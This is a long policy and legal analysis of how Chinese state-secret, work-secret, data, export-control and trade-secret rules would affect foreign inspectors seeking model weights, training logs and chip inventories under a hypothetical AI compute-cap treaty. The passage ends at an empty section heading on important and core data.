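# Whether China would treat AI model weights, training records and chip inventories as state secrets or important data

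## What would foreign inspectors ask to see, and what kinds of secrecy could cover it?

An international agreement to limit the most powerful AI systems would need inspections, much as agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons do, because governments would not take a rival's word for what it trains. Inspectors would want to see model weights, training-run records and chip inventories. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds them can run and modify the model. Training-run records are the logs of the process that produced those numbers. A chip inventory lists the AI chips an operator holds, with their type, quantity, serial numbers and location.

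China matters here because its AI developers are the strongest outside the United States and because Chinese law restricts what people and companies may pass to foreigners. Separate statutes cover state secrets, data and technology exports. How they apply to model weights, training records and chip inventories would largely determine what a foreign inspector could lawfully see. No Chinese authority appears to have published a decision classifying any of these items, so analysts have to infer their status from the wording of the rules and from how officials apply them elsewhere.

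### An inspection

Suppose an agreement bars developers from using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run, a figure chosen only for illustration. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total used in training measures the size of the run. An inspector visits a data center in China, where a cloud company owns the building and the chips and rents them to an AI developer. The developer has declared a hundred-day run that used 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under the cap. The inspector has to find out whether the declaration is true and whether a bigger, undeclared run took place.

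An inspector can use the chip inventory to estimate the most computation a training run could have used. This is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed the software reaches in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. For 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for a hundred days, the total is about 6.9 × 10²⁵, so the declaration is at least plausible. But the same chips at the same efficiency would cross the cap on day 145, or in 58 days if the software could use every chip at full speed. The inspector can therefore work out from the inventory how quickly the site could break the agreement, but not whether it did. If the inventory includes serial numbers, the inspector can pick fifty and ask to see those chips, but this check would not reveal a second data center that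 was never listed.

To find out what the chips did, the inspector needs the training-run records, also called compute logs. A full set covers the chips used, the hours, the amount of computation, the training data, the settings, the results and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the software saves at intervals. The records can show whether the cluster spent its hundred days on one run or six. They can also expose a developer who cheats by splitting one large run into several small ones, each starting from the last checkpoint of the one before. Because the inspected party writes the records, an inspector would have to compare them with something harder to fake, such as the chip inventory or the site's electricity use.

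Model weights would prove rather little about compliance with a cap on training compute. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) for every token, or fragment of text, that the model reads. A model with one trillion parameters, all of them active, that reads 12 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP) to train. An inspector with the weights could count the parameters but couldn't tell how many tokens the model had read. The weights could still tie the training records to a real model, because an inspector could rerun a short stretch of training from one checkpoint and see whether the result matches the next. Weights would matter far more under an agreement that limited what models can do, since someone would then have to test the model itself.

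### What a rival could gain

The items most useful to an inspector are not necessarily the ones that would do the most damage if leaked. A rival who obtained a model's weights would have the model itself, and could skip the cost of training, strip out the safeguards, and search for flaws to exploit in the versions that Chinese customers use. Chinese companies already publish the weights of many of their models, and an inspector could download those without visiting China, so the hard case is the unpublished model. According to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Chinese authorities discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.AI and other companies whether to restrict overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

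Training records would show a rival how a model was trained without giving it the model itself. A competitor would find it very useful to know the settings that worked, the mixture of training data and the failed experiments, which it could avoid repeating. An intelligence service would care about other details in the same records, such as how efficiently the software runs on Chinese-made chips. But the inspector in this scenario needs only the small part of the records that shows which chips ran, for how long, and how many operations they performed. The data and the settings have almost no bearing on the cap, and they are the part most likely to be legally protected.

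A chip inventory's value is strategic, and recent remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent show why Washington would want one. Quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that China can buy under US licenses, because they were building up chips of their own. He thought they were "probably many years behind". A list of chip types and quantities would give Washington a count to use instead of that guess. The list could also incriminate the operator. If the inspector found Nvidia chips more advanced than the H200, Washington would want to know how they got there, and the serial numbers might help it find out. An operator in that position would have reason to refuse the request even if China had no secrecy law.

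Even a complete inventory of Chinese sites would miss the chips that Chinese companies use abroad. AsiaOne reported that in mid-November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A run on those chips would count toward a developer's total under any sensible cap, but an inspector in a Chinese data center would see no trace of it.

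### Where US-China talks on AI stand

No agreement of this kind exists, and talks between the two governments are far from one. At a Beijing summit in May 2026, the two countries agreed to hold talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The first session took place in September as part of the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, around Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the governments set up a standing dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which nearly match, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S.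 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would then tell the other. On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military decision that uses AI. Trump spoke against global AI rules at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*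 (2026). Shenzhen was the presidents' third meeting of the year, with a fourth due in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). None of these announcements mentions a cap on training, an inspection, or an exchange of weights, logs or chip lists.

The inspection described above is hypothetical and may remain so for some time, but Beijing already has reason to worry about what one would reveal. The former US officials in Chow's article defend the talks by saying they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, and officials in Beijing can read that argument too. An inspection would give foreigners serial numbers rather than the hints they get from talks, and Chinese law gives the state several ways to withhold them.

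### Six kinds of protection

The table sets out the categories that could cover what the inspector asks for.

| Category | What it is | Who assigns it | What it broadly forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| State secret | A matter bearing on China's national security and interests, which officials classify by legal procedure and only a limited group may know for a limited time | State organs and units with the power to classify, guided by secrecy catalogs (official lists, by field, of matters to classify) | Disclosure outside the approved group; passing it to foreigners without approval |
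| Work secret | Information of a state organ or unit that is not a state secret but would cause certain adverse effects if it leaked | The organ or unit that holds it | Disclosure outside that body's own rules |
| Core data | The most strictly protected class of data under the Data Security Law | Central authorities, working with the regulators of each sector | Handling it outside the strictest controls, at home or across the border |
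| Important data | Data whose leak, alteration or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health | Regional and sector regulators, through catalogs; companies must identify and report what they hold | Sending it abroad without a government security assessment |
| Export-controlled technology | Technology on the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (the export catalog) | The commerce and science ministries | Exporting prohibited technology at all, or restricted technology without a license |
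| Trade secret | Commercially valuable information that its holder keeps confidential | The holder, by taking steps to protect it | Taking, using or disclosing it without the holder's consent |

One statute ranks core data and important data relative to each other, but the other categories in the table, including state secrets, belong to separate regimes with different tests. Secrecy officials ask whether a matter belongs to a classified field, a data regulator asks what harm a leak would cause, and the commerce ministry asks whether a technology is on its list. That list may soon cover much more AI. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies.

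Trade-secret law would allow the developer in the scenario to show its settings to an inspector, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement. The other five regimes protect the state or the public, so the developer's consent would not lift their restrictions. From here on, "protected material" means material covered by those five regimes.

One file can fall under several legal regimes at once. The settings in a log from the hundred-day run, for example, are the developer's trade secret. If they also describe a training method on the export catalog, taking the log out of China is an export of technology. The part that describes the training data might contain records that a regulator counts as important data. And if a ministry commissioned the model, the log may contain details that the ministry treats as a work secret or has classified. If all of these apply, an inspector who wants the whole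 file needs the developer's consent, an export license, a security assessment and the ministry's permission. People outside China who ask whether weights are "a state secret" tend to miss that a "no" would not by itself make it lawful to hand them over.

Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, a client note on the revised Law on Guarding State Secrets that came into force in May 2024, warns that ordinary business data may turn out to be a state secret, a work secret or important data. The risk is higher, it says, for data about government agencies, state-owned enterprises or sensitive sectors. It advises companies to keep investigations inside China as far as possible and to check Chinese requirements before giving information to foreign regulators. Law firms tend to be cautious, and this one states that it is not licensed to practice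 Chinese law, so the note is better evidence of how companies behave than of how a Chinese authority would rule. A cloud company that cannot tell which rules cover its chip list will probably refuse to show the list to inspectors until it has asked Beijing.

The same note describes a newer provision that requires bodies regulated by the secrecy law to take security measures when they handle data that could amount to a state secret once combined or linked with other data. Secrecy officials may not care about twenty thousand chips in one commercial data center, but a list of every large cluster in the country, with locations, could be a state secret even if each entry is harmless. Inspectors enforcing a cap on training would need that complete list, because a developer could hide a forbidden run in any cluster it left out.

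## How does information become a state secret in China, and who decides?

Under Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), information becomes a state secret only after officials identify it as one through a legal procedure. Read literally, this means that a national list of AI clusters would not be a state secret until it had gone through that procedure, however much damage a leak would do, but Chinese authorities have not always read the article so literally.

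The current text of China's state secrets law was adopted in February 2024 and was still the latest revision in March 2026, according to JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法（仮訳）* (2026), a translation by Japan's trade promotion agency. Most of the procedure is in two lower-ranking instruments. The State Council, China's cabinet, brought implementing regulations into force in September 2024, and 云阳县信访办公室 (2024), a county petitions office, circulated them in full to its staff. 国家保密局's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), the national secrecy bureau's provisions on classification, took effect in May 2025.

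### Fields and levels

Article 13 of the law lists six fields of state secrets: major policy decisions, defense, diplomacy, economic and social development, science and technology, and state security and criminal investigation. A seventh item covers anything else the secrecy bureau determines to be secret. A matter in any of these fields qualifies if a leak may harm the country's security or interests. An unreleased frontier model or a plan for a national computing network could plausibly meet that test, but so could many other things. The classification level depends on how severe the harm would be.

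| Level | Harm from a leak | Normal maximum term | Who can classify at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (绝密) | Extremely serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies, and units they authorize |
| Secret (机密) | Serious | 20 years | The same, plus prefecture-level city bodies and units they authorize |
| Confidential (秘密) | Some harm | 10 years | The same as for secret |

The maximum terms apply unless other rules provide otherwise, and officials use this exception. In surveying and mapping, for instance, they keep whole categories of maps and measurements secret at the middle level for a "long-term" period, which has no end date.

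### The secrecy catalogs

Officials are supposed to classify information using secrecy catalogs, not directly from Article 13. The secrecy bureau issues the catalogs for each field, alone or with the ministry concerned, except for military catalogs, which the Central Military Commission issues. Each catalog has a main text that describes the field's secrets in general terms and a table that lists each item's name, its secrecy level, how long it stays secret, who may see it, and the tier of government where it arises.

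The mapping catalog is at least partly public and gives an idea of what these documents look like. Its main text, 自然资源部、国家保密局's *测绘地理信息管理工作国家秘密范围的规定* (2020), lists harms. For example, a matter is confidential if a leak would damage the country's core mapping technology or the protection of its intellectual property. This wording is loose enough to cover most good mapping software. The table, which appears as gov.cn's *测绘地理信息管理工作国家秘密目录* (2020), is much more specific, and a surveyor can more or less tell from it whether a file is secret. Gravity data are secret if they are finer than a grid of five arc minutes and accurate to better than five milligals. Parameters for converting between national and local coordinates are secret if they are accurate to better than ten centimeters.

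One row of that table covers the algorithms and parameters of the state-approved technique for processing geographic data to protect secrets, so a catalog can list software if its drafters choose. Other rows contain only the word "omitted" (略), presumably because their entries are too sensitive to print.

The existence of a secret item isn't always secret. Beijing's *2020 版北京市测绘成果目录*, a public list of the city's survey products, has a section for state secrets that gives their names and quantities, including 8,450 sheets of 1:500 maps for the area inside the Fourth Ring Road and 1,329 elevation benchmarks. The list shows that Chinese authorities can keep items secret while publishing how many there are, but not that they would treat chips the same way.

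It is hard to say how many other catalogs are public. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, reprinted a number of older ones in 2007, including those for the courts and for family planning. The law requires publication only "within the relevant scope", which can mean only to certain officials, and the secrecy bureau's provisions require a catalog whose contents are state secrets to have its own secrecy level and term. No public catalog appears to name AI, computing or chips. Such an entry would most likely be in the catalog of science and technology secrets, which the secrecy bureau and the science ministry draw up together and which does not seem to be public either. An AI company that finds no entry for its work therefore can't tell whether none exists or whether it is in an unpublished catalog.

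### From draft to stamp

Suppose an official in a central ministry writes a plan for a network of AI clusters. The official must immediately compare it with the catalogs and with the checklist the ministry compiles from them, then propose a secrecy level, a term and a list of people who may see it. A classification officer, who is either the head of the ministry or someone the head has designated, approves or rejects the proposal. The written record names the official, the officer and the basis for the decision. The level must match the one in the catalog, and the term may not exceed the catalog's maximum. Finally, the official marks the cover with the level, a star and the term.

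The 2024 revision tightened several of these steps. NPC Observer, a site that follows China's legislature, prints the 2010 and 2024 texts side by side, which makes the changes easy to find:

- Drafters of catalogs must now follow principles of necessity and reasonableness and have their choices assessed scientifically.
- Officials must label electronic files as well as paper and disks, and where possible they may mark the particular passages that are secret, known as secret points (密点), rather than just the whole document.
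- The old text held that officials "should not" put a secrecy label on material that isn't secret. The new one forbids it.
- Every body must review its secrets each year, where the old law asked for review at regular intervals, and staff can face discipline if a failure to review has serious consequences.

However, the secrecy bureau can now issue a civilian catalog alone, whereas the 2010 law required it to agree each one with the central body responsible for the field. If the bureau wanted an entry on model weights and the industry ministry objected, the bureau would no longer strictly need the ministry's agreement.

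Companies and government bodies below the level of prefecture-level cities have no classifying power of their own, but a central, provincial or city body can grant it to them. Such a body can authorize a unit that regularly produces secrets, defined as an average of at least six new state secrets a year over the past three years. It can also authorize a unit that does classified work on its behalf, but only for the matters involved in that work. The authorization must be in writing, normally lasts no more than five years, and does not allow the recipient to authorize anyone else. A state laboratory with a steady flow of defense contracts could easily qualify, but a commercial chatbot developer would have trouble averaging six new secrets a year.

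But a company without this power may still have to mark documents, through what the rules call derivative classification. If the ministry hires a cloud company to design one of the clusters in its classified plan, the company must give its design the plan's classification to the extent that the design summarizes, reorganizes or fills in details of the plan. The implementing regulations also require this when the new document reproduces a secret exactly, touches one of its secret points, or falls under an explicit instruction from the original classifier. The design of the cooling system may well be secret under these rules. Work that arises from a classified project but meets none of these conditions, such as a contract for cleaning the offices, should stay unmarked.

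### When no catalog covers the matter

Officials can start protecting a matter as a state secret even if they find no entry for it. This is important for AI developers because the technology is newer than many of the rules. If a government body or a unit that handles state secrets believes that a matter meets the law's general test, it proposes a secrecy level, how long the secrecy should last and who may have access. It also starts protecting the material and reports to the secrecy authorities within ten working days. The national bureau handles proposed top secrets and all matters from central bodies, while the provincial bureau handles the rest. The bureau then has ten working days to decide.

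The material is off limits until the bureau rules. A body that wanted to keep a document from an inspector could propose a secrecy level for it and lawfully withhold it for about four weeks, even if the bureau then ruled that it was not secret. Nothing in the procedure prevents this, though I expect few officials would put such a tactic in writing.

The secrecy bureau's provisions now set out a similar process for combined data, which addresses the worry that a complete list of clusters could be sensitive even if each entry is harmless. If combined data reach a certain precision or scale and meet the law's general test, but no catalog covers them, the body that holds them must protect them at once and report to the central ministry in charge of the sector. The provisions give no number for either precision or scale, whereas the mapping table sets thresholds in arc minutes and milligals. An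 official will therefore have to guess whether a list of fifty data centers is large enough, and it is safer to guess that it is.

If one body thinks another has classified something wrongly, it can object to the original classifier and then appeal to the secrecy authorities. Until they rule, everyone must protect the material at the highest level that any party has claimed. Only government bodies and units that handle state secrets can use this process, so it is not open to foreign inspectors or to ordinary companies that want to show inspectors their files.

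### Science and technology secrets

Technology is subject to both the general secrecy rules and the *科学技术保密规定* (2015), which the science ministry and the secrecy bureau issued jointly. No later revision appears to have replaced the 2015 rules. Under Article 9, officials should classify a scientific or technical matter if a leak could weaken defense or public security, reduce the international competitiveness of Chinese science and technology, constrain long-term economic and social development, or harm the country's reputation, rights or foreign relations.

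The competitiveness criterion is so wide that almost any unpublished technique that gives a Chinese AI developer an edge over an American one would satisfy it. Article 11 limits what officials can classify. They may not classify what is already public in China or abroad, which covers any model that a developer has released for download. They also may not classify something if they can't effectively control who knows it. A developer could make a decent argument that many training techniques are beyond control, because engineers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Unreleased weights on a guarded server are easier to contain. Even when information about science and technology can be classified, it should in principle not be top secret unless a leak would do extremely serious harm.

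The rules apply most directly to state-funded projects. The responsible bodies must consider classification when they plan research programs, approve a project, evaluate its results and accept the finished work. If they classify a project, each level signs a secrecy agreement with the next, from the funding body to the contractor, the project leader and the individual researchers. The contractor keeps a register of documents, submits papers and patent applications for secrecy review, and in principle hires no foreigners for the project. The core information to be protected can include the project's goals and methods, sensitive data, and key know-how, parameters and processes. The Chinese word for parameters here, 参数, is also the usual word for the numbers in an AI model, but the rules date from 2015, and their drafters can hardly have had large language models in mind.

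A private company can come under the same rules without a state contract. Any organization or individual that produces something that should be a science and technology secret must first protect it and then apply for classification. A company without the power to classify applies to its superior body. If it has none, it applies to the ministry responsible for its line of business or, failing that, to the provincial science department. If the technology needs government approval to enter the market, the company applies instead to the central ministry that gave the approval. The rules leave open whether China's registration system for public AI services counts as this kind of approval.

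All this assumes that the company submits its technology for classification. The rules contain no express procedure for officials to classify a private company's invention that nobody has submitted, though a ministry that wanted to do so could presumably press the company to apply. The company has reasons not to apply. Classification would complicate hiring, publication and foreign sales, and the company would have to judge whether its technology qualifies without necessarily being able to read the catalog. But if it judges wrongly and the technology leaks, investigators may ask the secrecy bureau to decide afterwards whether the technology was a state secret.

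### Secrets that officials identify afterwards

Under Article 53 of China's state secrets law, the supervisory and judicial authorities handling a suspected leak can ask the national or provincial secrecy bureau to appraise whether the material is a state secret and at what level. The implementing regulations give the bureau 30 days, or 60 with an extension, not counting time it spends consulting experts. Neither the law nor the regulations give the accused a right to request an appraisal or to appeal the result to a different body.

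In principle, an appraisal identifies an existing secret rather than creating one, because the bureau applies existing law and catalogs. This makes little practical difference to someone who handled an unmarked file. Under a 2001 Supreme People's Court interpretation on supplying secrets to foreigners, a person can be guilty of supplying a state secret if they knew or should have known that an unmarked item bore on national security, although the missing label may help their defense.

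Xue Feng, a Chinese-born American geologist, arranged for his employer, the American consultancy IHS, to buy a database with the coordinates of more than 30,000 oil and gas wells belonging to China's largest state oil company and its listed subsidiary. In July 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison over the database and some documents on the geology of onshore wells. Xue maintained that he had thought the database was an ordinary commercial product, and officials reportedly classified it only after the sale. If they did, he was punished partly for the sale of information that nobody had yet classified under the procedure in Article 2.

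The verdict came about three months before the 2010 version of the law took effect, so it shows what the authorities were once willing to do rather than what they would do today. But the 2024 revision kept the 2010 law's appraisal article almost word for word, and the newer rules don't clearly bar a repeat.

In May 2023, Chinese state television reported raids on Capvision, a Shanghai consultancy that arranged paid conversations between industry experts and clients, many of them foreign. It accused experts of passing on state secrets and intelligence in sensitive fields, including defense, and reported that one, a researcher at a state-owned company, had been sentenced to six years in prison. Public accounts do not establish which catalog entries were involved or whether the information was classified before the experts spoke, so the case is poor evidence of retroactive classification. It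 is better evidence that the authorities treat answers given in conversation as potential secrets, which would matter to an engineer showing an inspector around.

### Information that nobody has classified

Charges in such cases often cover more than state secrets. China's Criminal Law also punishes people who supply "intelligence" to foreigners. The 2001 interpretation defines intelligence as information that bears on national security and interests and either is not yet public or should not be public under the relevant rules. The secrecy bureau appraises both intelligence and state secrets.

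The Counter-Espionage Law covers still more information. Since July 2023, its definition of espionage has included the theft, purchase or illegal provision of state secrets, intelligence, and other "documents, data, materials or items" that bear on national security and interests. The earlier version covered only state secrets and intelligence. The foreign party can be any institution, organization or individual, not just a spy agency. Material in the added category does not have to be classified, and there is no catalog, label or time limit for it. If the conduct falls short of a crime, state security officers can still detain a person for up to 15 days and impose a fine.

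CBL's *China’s Expansive State Secret Laws Explained*, a guide for foreign businesses, warns that security agencies could use this law to quietly expand the definition of a state secret. They have little need to, because the law already covers material that is not a state secret if someone steals it, pries into it, buys it or provides it illegally. An operator that gave an inspector an unclassified chip list under a valid official approval could make a good case that it had not provided the list illegally. If it handed over the list on its own initiative, it would be relying on a state security officer to agree that the list had no bearing on national security.

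### Does the 2024 revision narrow officials' discretion?

CBL's guide gives the most pessimistic account of the system, arguing that Chinese law turns much everyday business information, and even public information, into secrets. It is not a very careful source. It gives the maximum term for the middle level of secrecy as 30 years, when the law sets 20, and it cites as current 2017 rules that the secrecy bureau has repealed. Its claim about public information also conflicts with Article 29 of the bureau's 2025 provisions, which forbids officials to classify anything already lawfully public. The same article excludes trade secrets, but this gives companies limited protection, because an official who decides that a file is a state secret will not accept that it is only a trade secret. The guide is more persuasive about practice. It describes agencies that copy the text of secret documents without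 the label, so the recipient has no warning.

Chinese officials describe the revision as a move toward precision. In *新修订《中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法》自2024年5月1日起施行* (2024), an explainer on a county government's website, an unnamed official calls precise classification the foundation of secrecy work and timely declassification a condition for making good use of information. China Justice Observer's *China Revises State Secrets Protection Law* also lists the necessity test and the annual review among the revision's highlights. In *China further enhances state secrets protection* (2024), the law firm Baker McKenzie calls the definition "broad and vague" but expects the labeling and review rules to add certainty, and it predicts no substantial effect on the ordinary business of most multinationals. It advises more care in high technology, among other sectors, and for companies that deal often with state-owned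 enterprises.

An official classifying routine paperwork, such as a map covered by the mapping catalog, has less room to over-classify than before, and a superior can check the decision against a written record. But these constraints depend on the catalog, and AI may not have one, or may have one that outsiders can't read. Decisions about model weights, training logs and chip inventories would then fall under the rules for unlisted matters, combined data and appraisals after a leak, which the revision left loose. In these cases, the secrecy bureau or a ministry applies a general test of harm, and only other official bodies can contest the result. Unlike a ministry, a purely commercial AI developer that is unsure whether its files are secret has no right to a ruling from the bureau.

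## What are work secrets, and do they reach AI companies?

Even if the secrecy bureau rules that a file is not a state secret, the ministry that holds it may have to keep it confidential as a work secret. Article 64 of the 2024 state secrets law covers matters that "organs and units" (机关、单位) produce or obtain while performing their functions and that are "not state secrets but would cause certain adverse effects if leaked". Organs and units must take the necessary measures to protect these matters, under separate rules on managing work secrets. The article sets no secrecy levels, time limits or labels, and doesn't specify who decides what qualifies.

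The October 2023 draft, which NPC Observer prints beside the final text, limited the relevant harms to obstructing a body's normal work or damaging national security or the public interest. It also required bodies to formally designate their work secrets. The final version dropped both the list of harms and the designation requirement, so an official can now rely on any adverse effect, including embarrassment.

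### The missing rules

No national rules on work secrets appear to be public, more than two years after the law took effect. The best evidence is Henan province's secrecy rules, in force since February 2026. Article 35 repeats the national definition almost word for word and requires bodies to protect work secrets under unspecified "relevant state provisions". Henan's drafters cited the state secrets law and its implementing regulations by name, so they would probably have named national rules on work secrets if they could cite any openly. Either the central government has not issued the rules or officials circulate them internally.

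If a declassified state secret still fits the definition of a work secret, the same article requires the body holding it to keep it as one, and not to publish it without a secrecy review and the consent of whoever first classified it. The secrecy bureau's 2025 provisions set a similar rule nationwide. A body must review its own declassified secrets before publishing them, and needs the original classifier's consent to publish anyone else's. A ministry that declassified its list of AI clusters would therefore still have to meet these requirements before an inspector could read it.

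### A civil servant's duty

Geotechnopolit, in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, traces the term "work secrets" to the Civil Servant Law of 2005, which lists keeping state secrets and work secrets among an official's duties (Article 12) and forbids disclosing either (Article 53). The blog compares work secrets to "controlled unclassified information", the American label for government material that is sensitive but not classified. In 2024, legislators added the duty to the State Secrets Law and extended it from individual officials to whole organizations.

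The penalties still fall mainly on officials. The offenses listed in Article 57 of the secrecy law all concern state secrets, apart from a catch-all for other violations. Someone who leaks a work secret is more likely to be disciplined under a 2020 law on public officials, which also applies to managers of state-owned enterprises and public research institutes. Passing the material to a foreigner is riskier, because if it bears on national security, prosecutors could treat it as "intelligence", which does not have to be classified.

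### Who counts as a "unit"?

Early press coverage presented Article 64 as a large extension of secrecy. Al Jazeera's *China broadens law on state secrets to include 'work secrets'* discussed it alongside the police raids on the consultancies Mintz Group and Bain and the detention of a Japanese pharmaceutical executive. NBC Chicago called work secrets a broad category and reported that precautions for state secrets would now also apply to them, although Article 64 refers to separate rules. Law firms worried mostly about the definition. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) said it was unclear what counts as a work secret, and Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* singled out Article 64 in a revision that was otherwise mostly modernization.

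Geotechnopolit disagrees, arguing that the provision protects sensitive information within government and does not extend to businesses or the general public. Baker McKenzie also places the duty on government agencies and on entities with access to state secrets. NBC Chicago quoted Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School calling the article "the most problematic". He was worried about overzealous government departments, which is compatible with the narrower view.

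The law's text mostly supports the narrower view, but less clearly than Geotechnopolit suggests. Article 7 defines organs and units as state organs and "units involved with state secrets", and the State Council's implementing regulations (国务院, 2024) repeat the definition, so the test is contact with state secrets rather than ownership. A private company that integrates classified computer systems must hold a secrecy qualification under Article 41, and it is hard to argue that such a company is not involved with state secrets. But Article 42 distinguishes organs and units from the enterprises they hire for secret work, which suggests that a contractor does not automatically become a unit.

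Article 64 is also limited to what a unit produces or obtains while "performing its functions" (履行职能), which normally means official duties. Training a commercial chatbot is not an official duty, so a private developer with no government work almost certainly has no work secrets of its own. Even a developer with a defense contract could argue that its commercial training logs fall outside the article.

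State-owned enterprises are harder to classify. China's state telecom carriers run large AI clusters and almost certainly handle state secrets, so they probably count as units. But 2010 rules from the regulator of central state-owned enterprises treat those companies' business and technical information as trade secrets unless it qualifies as a state secret. A carrier's chip list for its commercial cloud service is therefore probably a trade secret, while a list for a cluster it runs on a ministry's behalf could well be a work secret.

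Public research institutes are more likely to be covered, judging by their own rules. A teachers' college in Guangdong issued rules in 2012 that claimed work secrets in its teaching, research and management and barred staff from spreading them without approval. Northwest A&F University's secrecy rules, which an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has posted on its website, create a class of "internal matters" for anything that is not a state secret but is not yet suitable for release. Neither document interprets Article 64, but both show that public institutions used the category for ordinary academic work. A state laboratory that trains large models is unlikely to be less strict.

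Private companies do have to protect one kind of work secret. The Counter-Espionage Law requires every citizen and organization to keep confidential any counter-espionage work secrets they learn. If state security officers had visited a data center to investigate a suspected leak, the operator could not tell a foreign inspector about the investigation.

### The same chip count in two files

Suppose the cloud company in the hypothetical inspection records 20,000 AI chips in its asset ledger. At the company, that number is an ordinary business record and quite possibly a trade secret. China's new trade-secret provisions, which Hong Kong's trade department has reproduced in part, took effect on June 1, 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *With New Regulations China Modernizes the Administrative Regime to Protect Trade Secrets* (2026), they replace rules from 1995 and list in more detail the kinds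 of information a company can protect. The company can waive that protection and show the inspector the ledger, as long as no data, export or secrecy rule forbids it.

Suppose the company reports the same number to the industry ministry. The ministry has obtained it while performing its functions, and a leak could plausibly do harm, for instance by helping Washington find out who bought restricted chips or by making other companies less candid with the ministry. An official can therefore treat the ministry's copy as a work secret. Published rules don't require a formal decision first or give an inspector a way to challenge the official's judgment.

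Article 64 does not extend the ministry's duty to the company's ledger, and no public rule creates an equivalent of derivative classification for work secrets. The company would still be unwise to hand over material that began with the ministry, such as an official's comments on its return or the results of a government test of its model. And if the ministry told the company not to disclose its own chip count, the company would probably obey without asking for the legal basis.

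### What regulators already hold

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has files on most of the country's public chatbots. Since August 2023, developers of public-facing generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. Regulators can ask where the training data came from, how much there was, what kinds it included and how workers labeled it. The rules do not expressly require developers to hand over weights. The regulator publishes lists of approved services and their developers, but not the developers' filings, and its staff must keep companies' trade secrets confidential.

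An inspector checking a compute cap could use the amount of training data reported in those files. The one-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which kept it under the 10²⁶ cap. If its developer had reported 24 trillion to the regulator, the estimated computation would double and exceed the cap. But the measures exempt models that developers do not offer to the public in China, so a developer may not have filed anything for an unreleased frontier model.

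The industry ministry tracks computing capacity and has published a national total. It put China's AI computing capacity at 788 EFLOPS (788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) in mid-2025, equal to 788,000 of the chips in the hypothetical data center. But an inspector needs the breakdown by site, which could become a state secret under the rules on combined data. If the ministry gathered the figures in a statistical survey, the Statistics Law also forbids anyone to release returns that identify a respondent, or to use them for anything but statistics. The ministry could then be unable to release them even if it were willing to waive work secrecy.

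The commerce ministry has newer records, the export registrations that China has required since October 2026. A registration presumably identifies the exporter, the foreign recipient and the technology. That would help an inspector check whether a model had left the country, but it would reveal little about a training run that stayed in China.

Regulators may also have companies' data-security assessments. Measures in force since August 20, 2026 require companies that process important data to assess their risks every year and allow each sector's regulators to inspect how they do it, according to a summary in the Chinese-language Global Times. An assessment of an AI developer might describe its servers, its safeguards and their weaknesses. A regulator would have good reason to withhold this information from a foreign government, and an inspector counting chips does not need it.

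### Who should declare what

An agreement could avoid much of this difficulty by taking declarations from companies wherever possible. The table covers only work secrecy, so rules on state secrets, data and exports could still stop a company from declaring an item.

| What the inspector wants | Who should declare it | Is a ministry's release needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at a commercial site | The company that owns them, from its own ledger | No |
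| Chips, hours and operations used in a private developer's run | The developer, with the cloud company confirming use of the chips | No |
| Chips or training runs at a state laboratory | The laboratory | Probably, from the body that supervises it |
| Chips at a state-owned enterprise | The enterprise | Probably not for commercial work; probably for work on a ministry's behalf |
| A national list of AI clusters | The industry ministry | Yes, and possibly declassification |
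| What a company told its regulator in a filing, survey return or registration | The regulator that holds the file | Yes |

A company should write its declaration from its own records rather than reuse a form it filed with a regulator. The numbers may be identical, but the company can show that the records are its own, whereas an official could claim that the form is part of a government file.

A company that hides a cluster from inspectors will also leave it out of its declaration, so inspectors would want to compare the declaration with the ministry's records. Work secrecy matters most at this step. A ministry could presumably release its own work secrets if its leaders agreed, since no published national rule appears to forbid it. But officials risk discipline if they release a file without clear authority, and they risk very little by withholding it. Beijing would therefore have to commit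 its ministries to releasing specific records before inspections began.

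## How does information become important data or core data?

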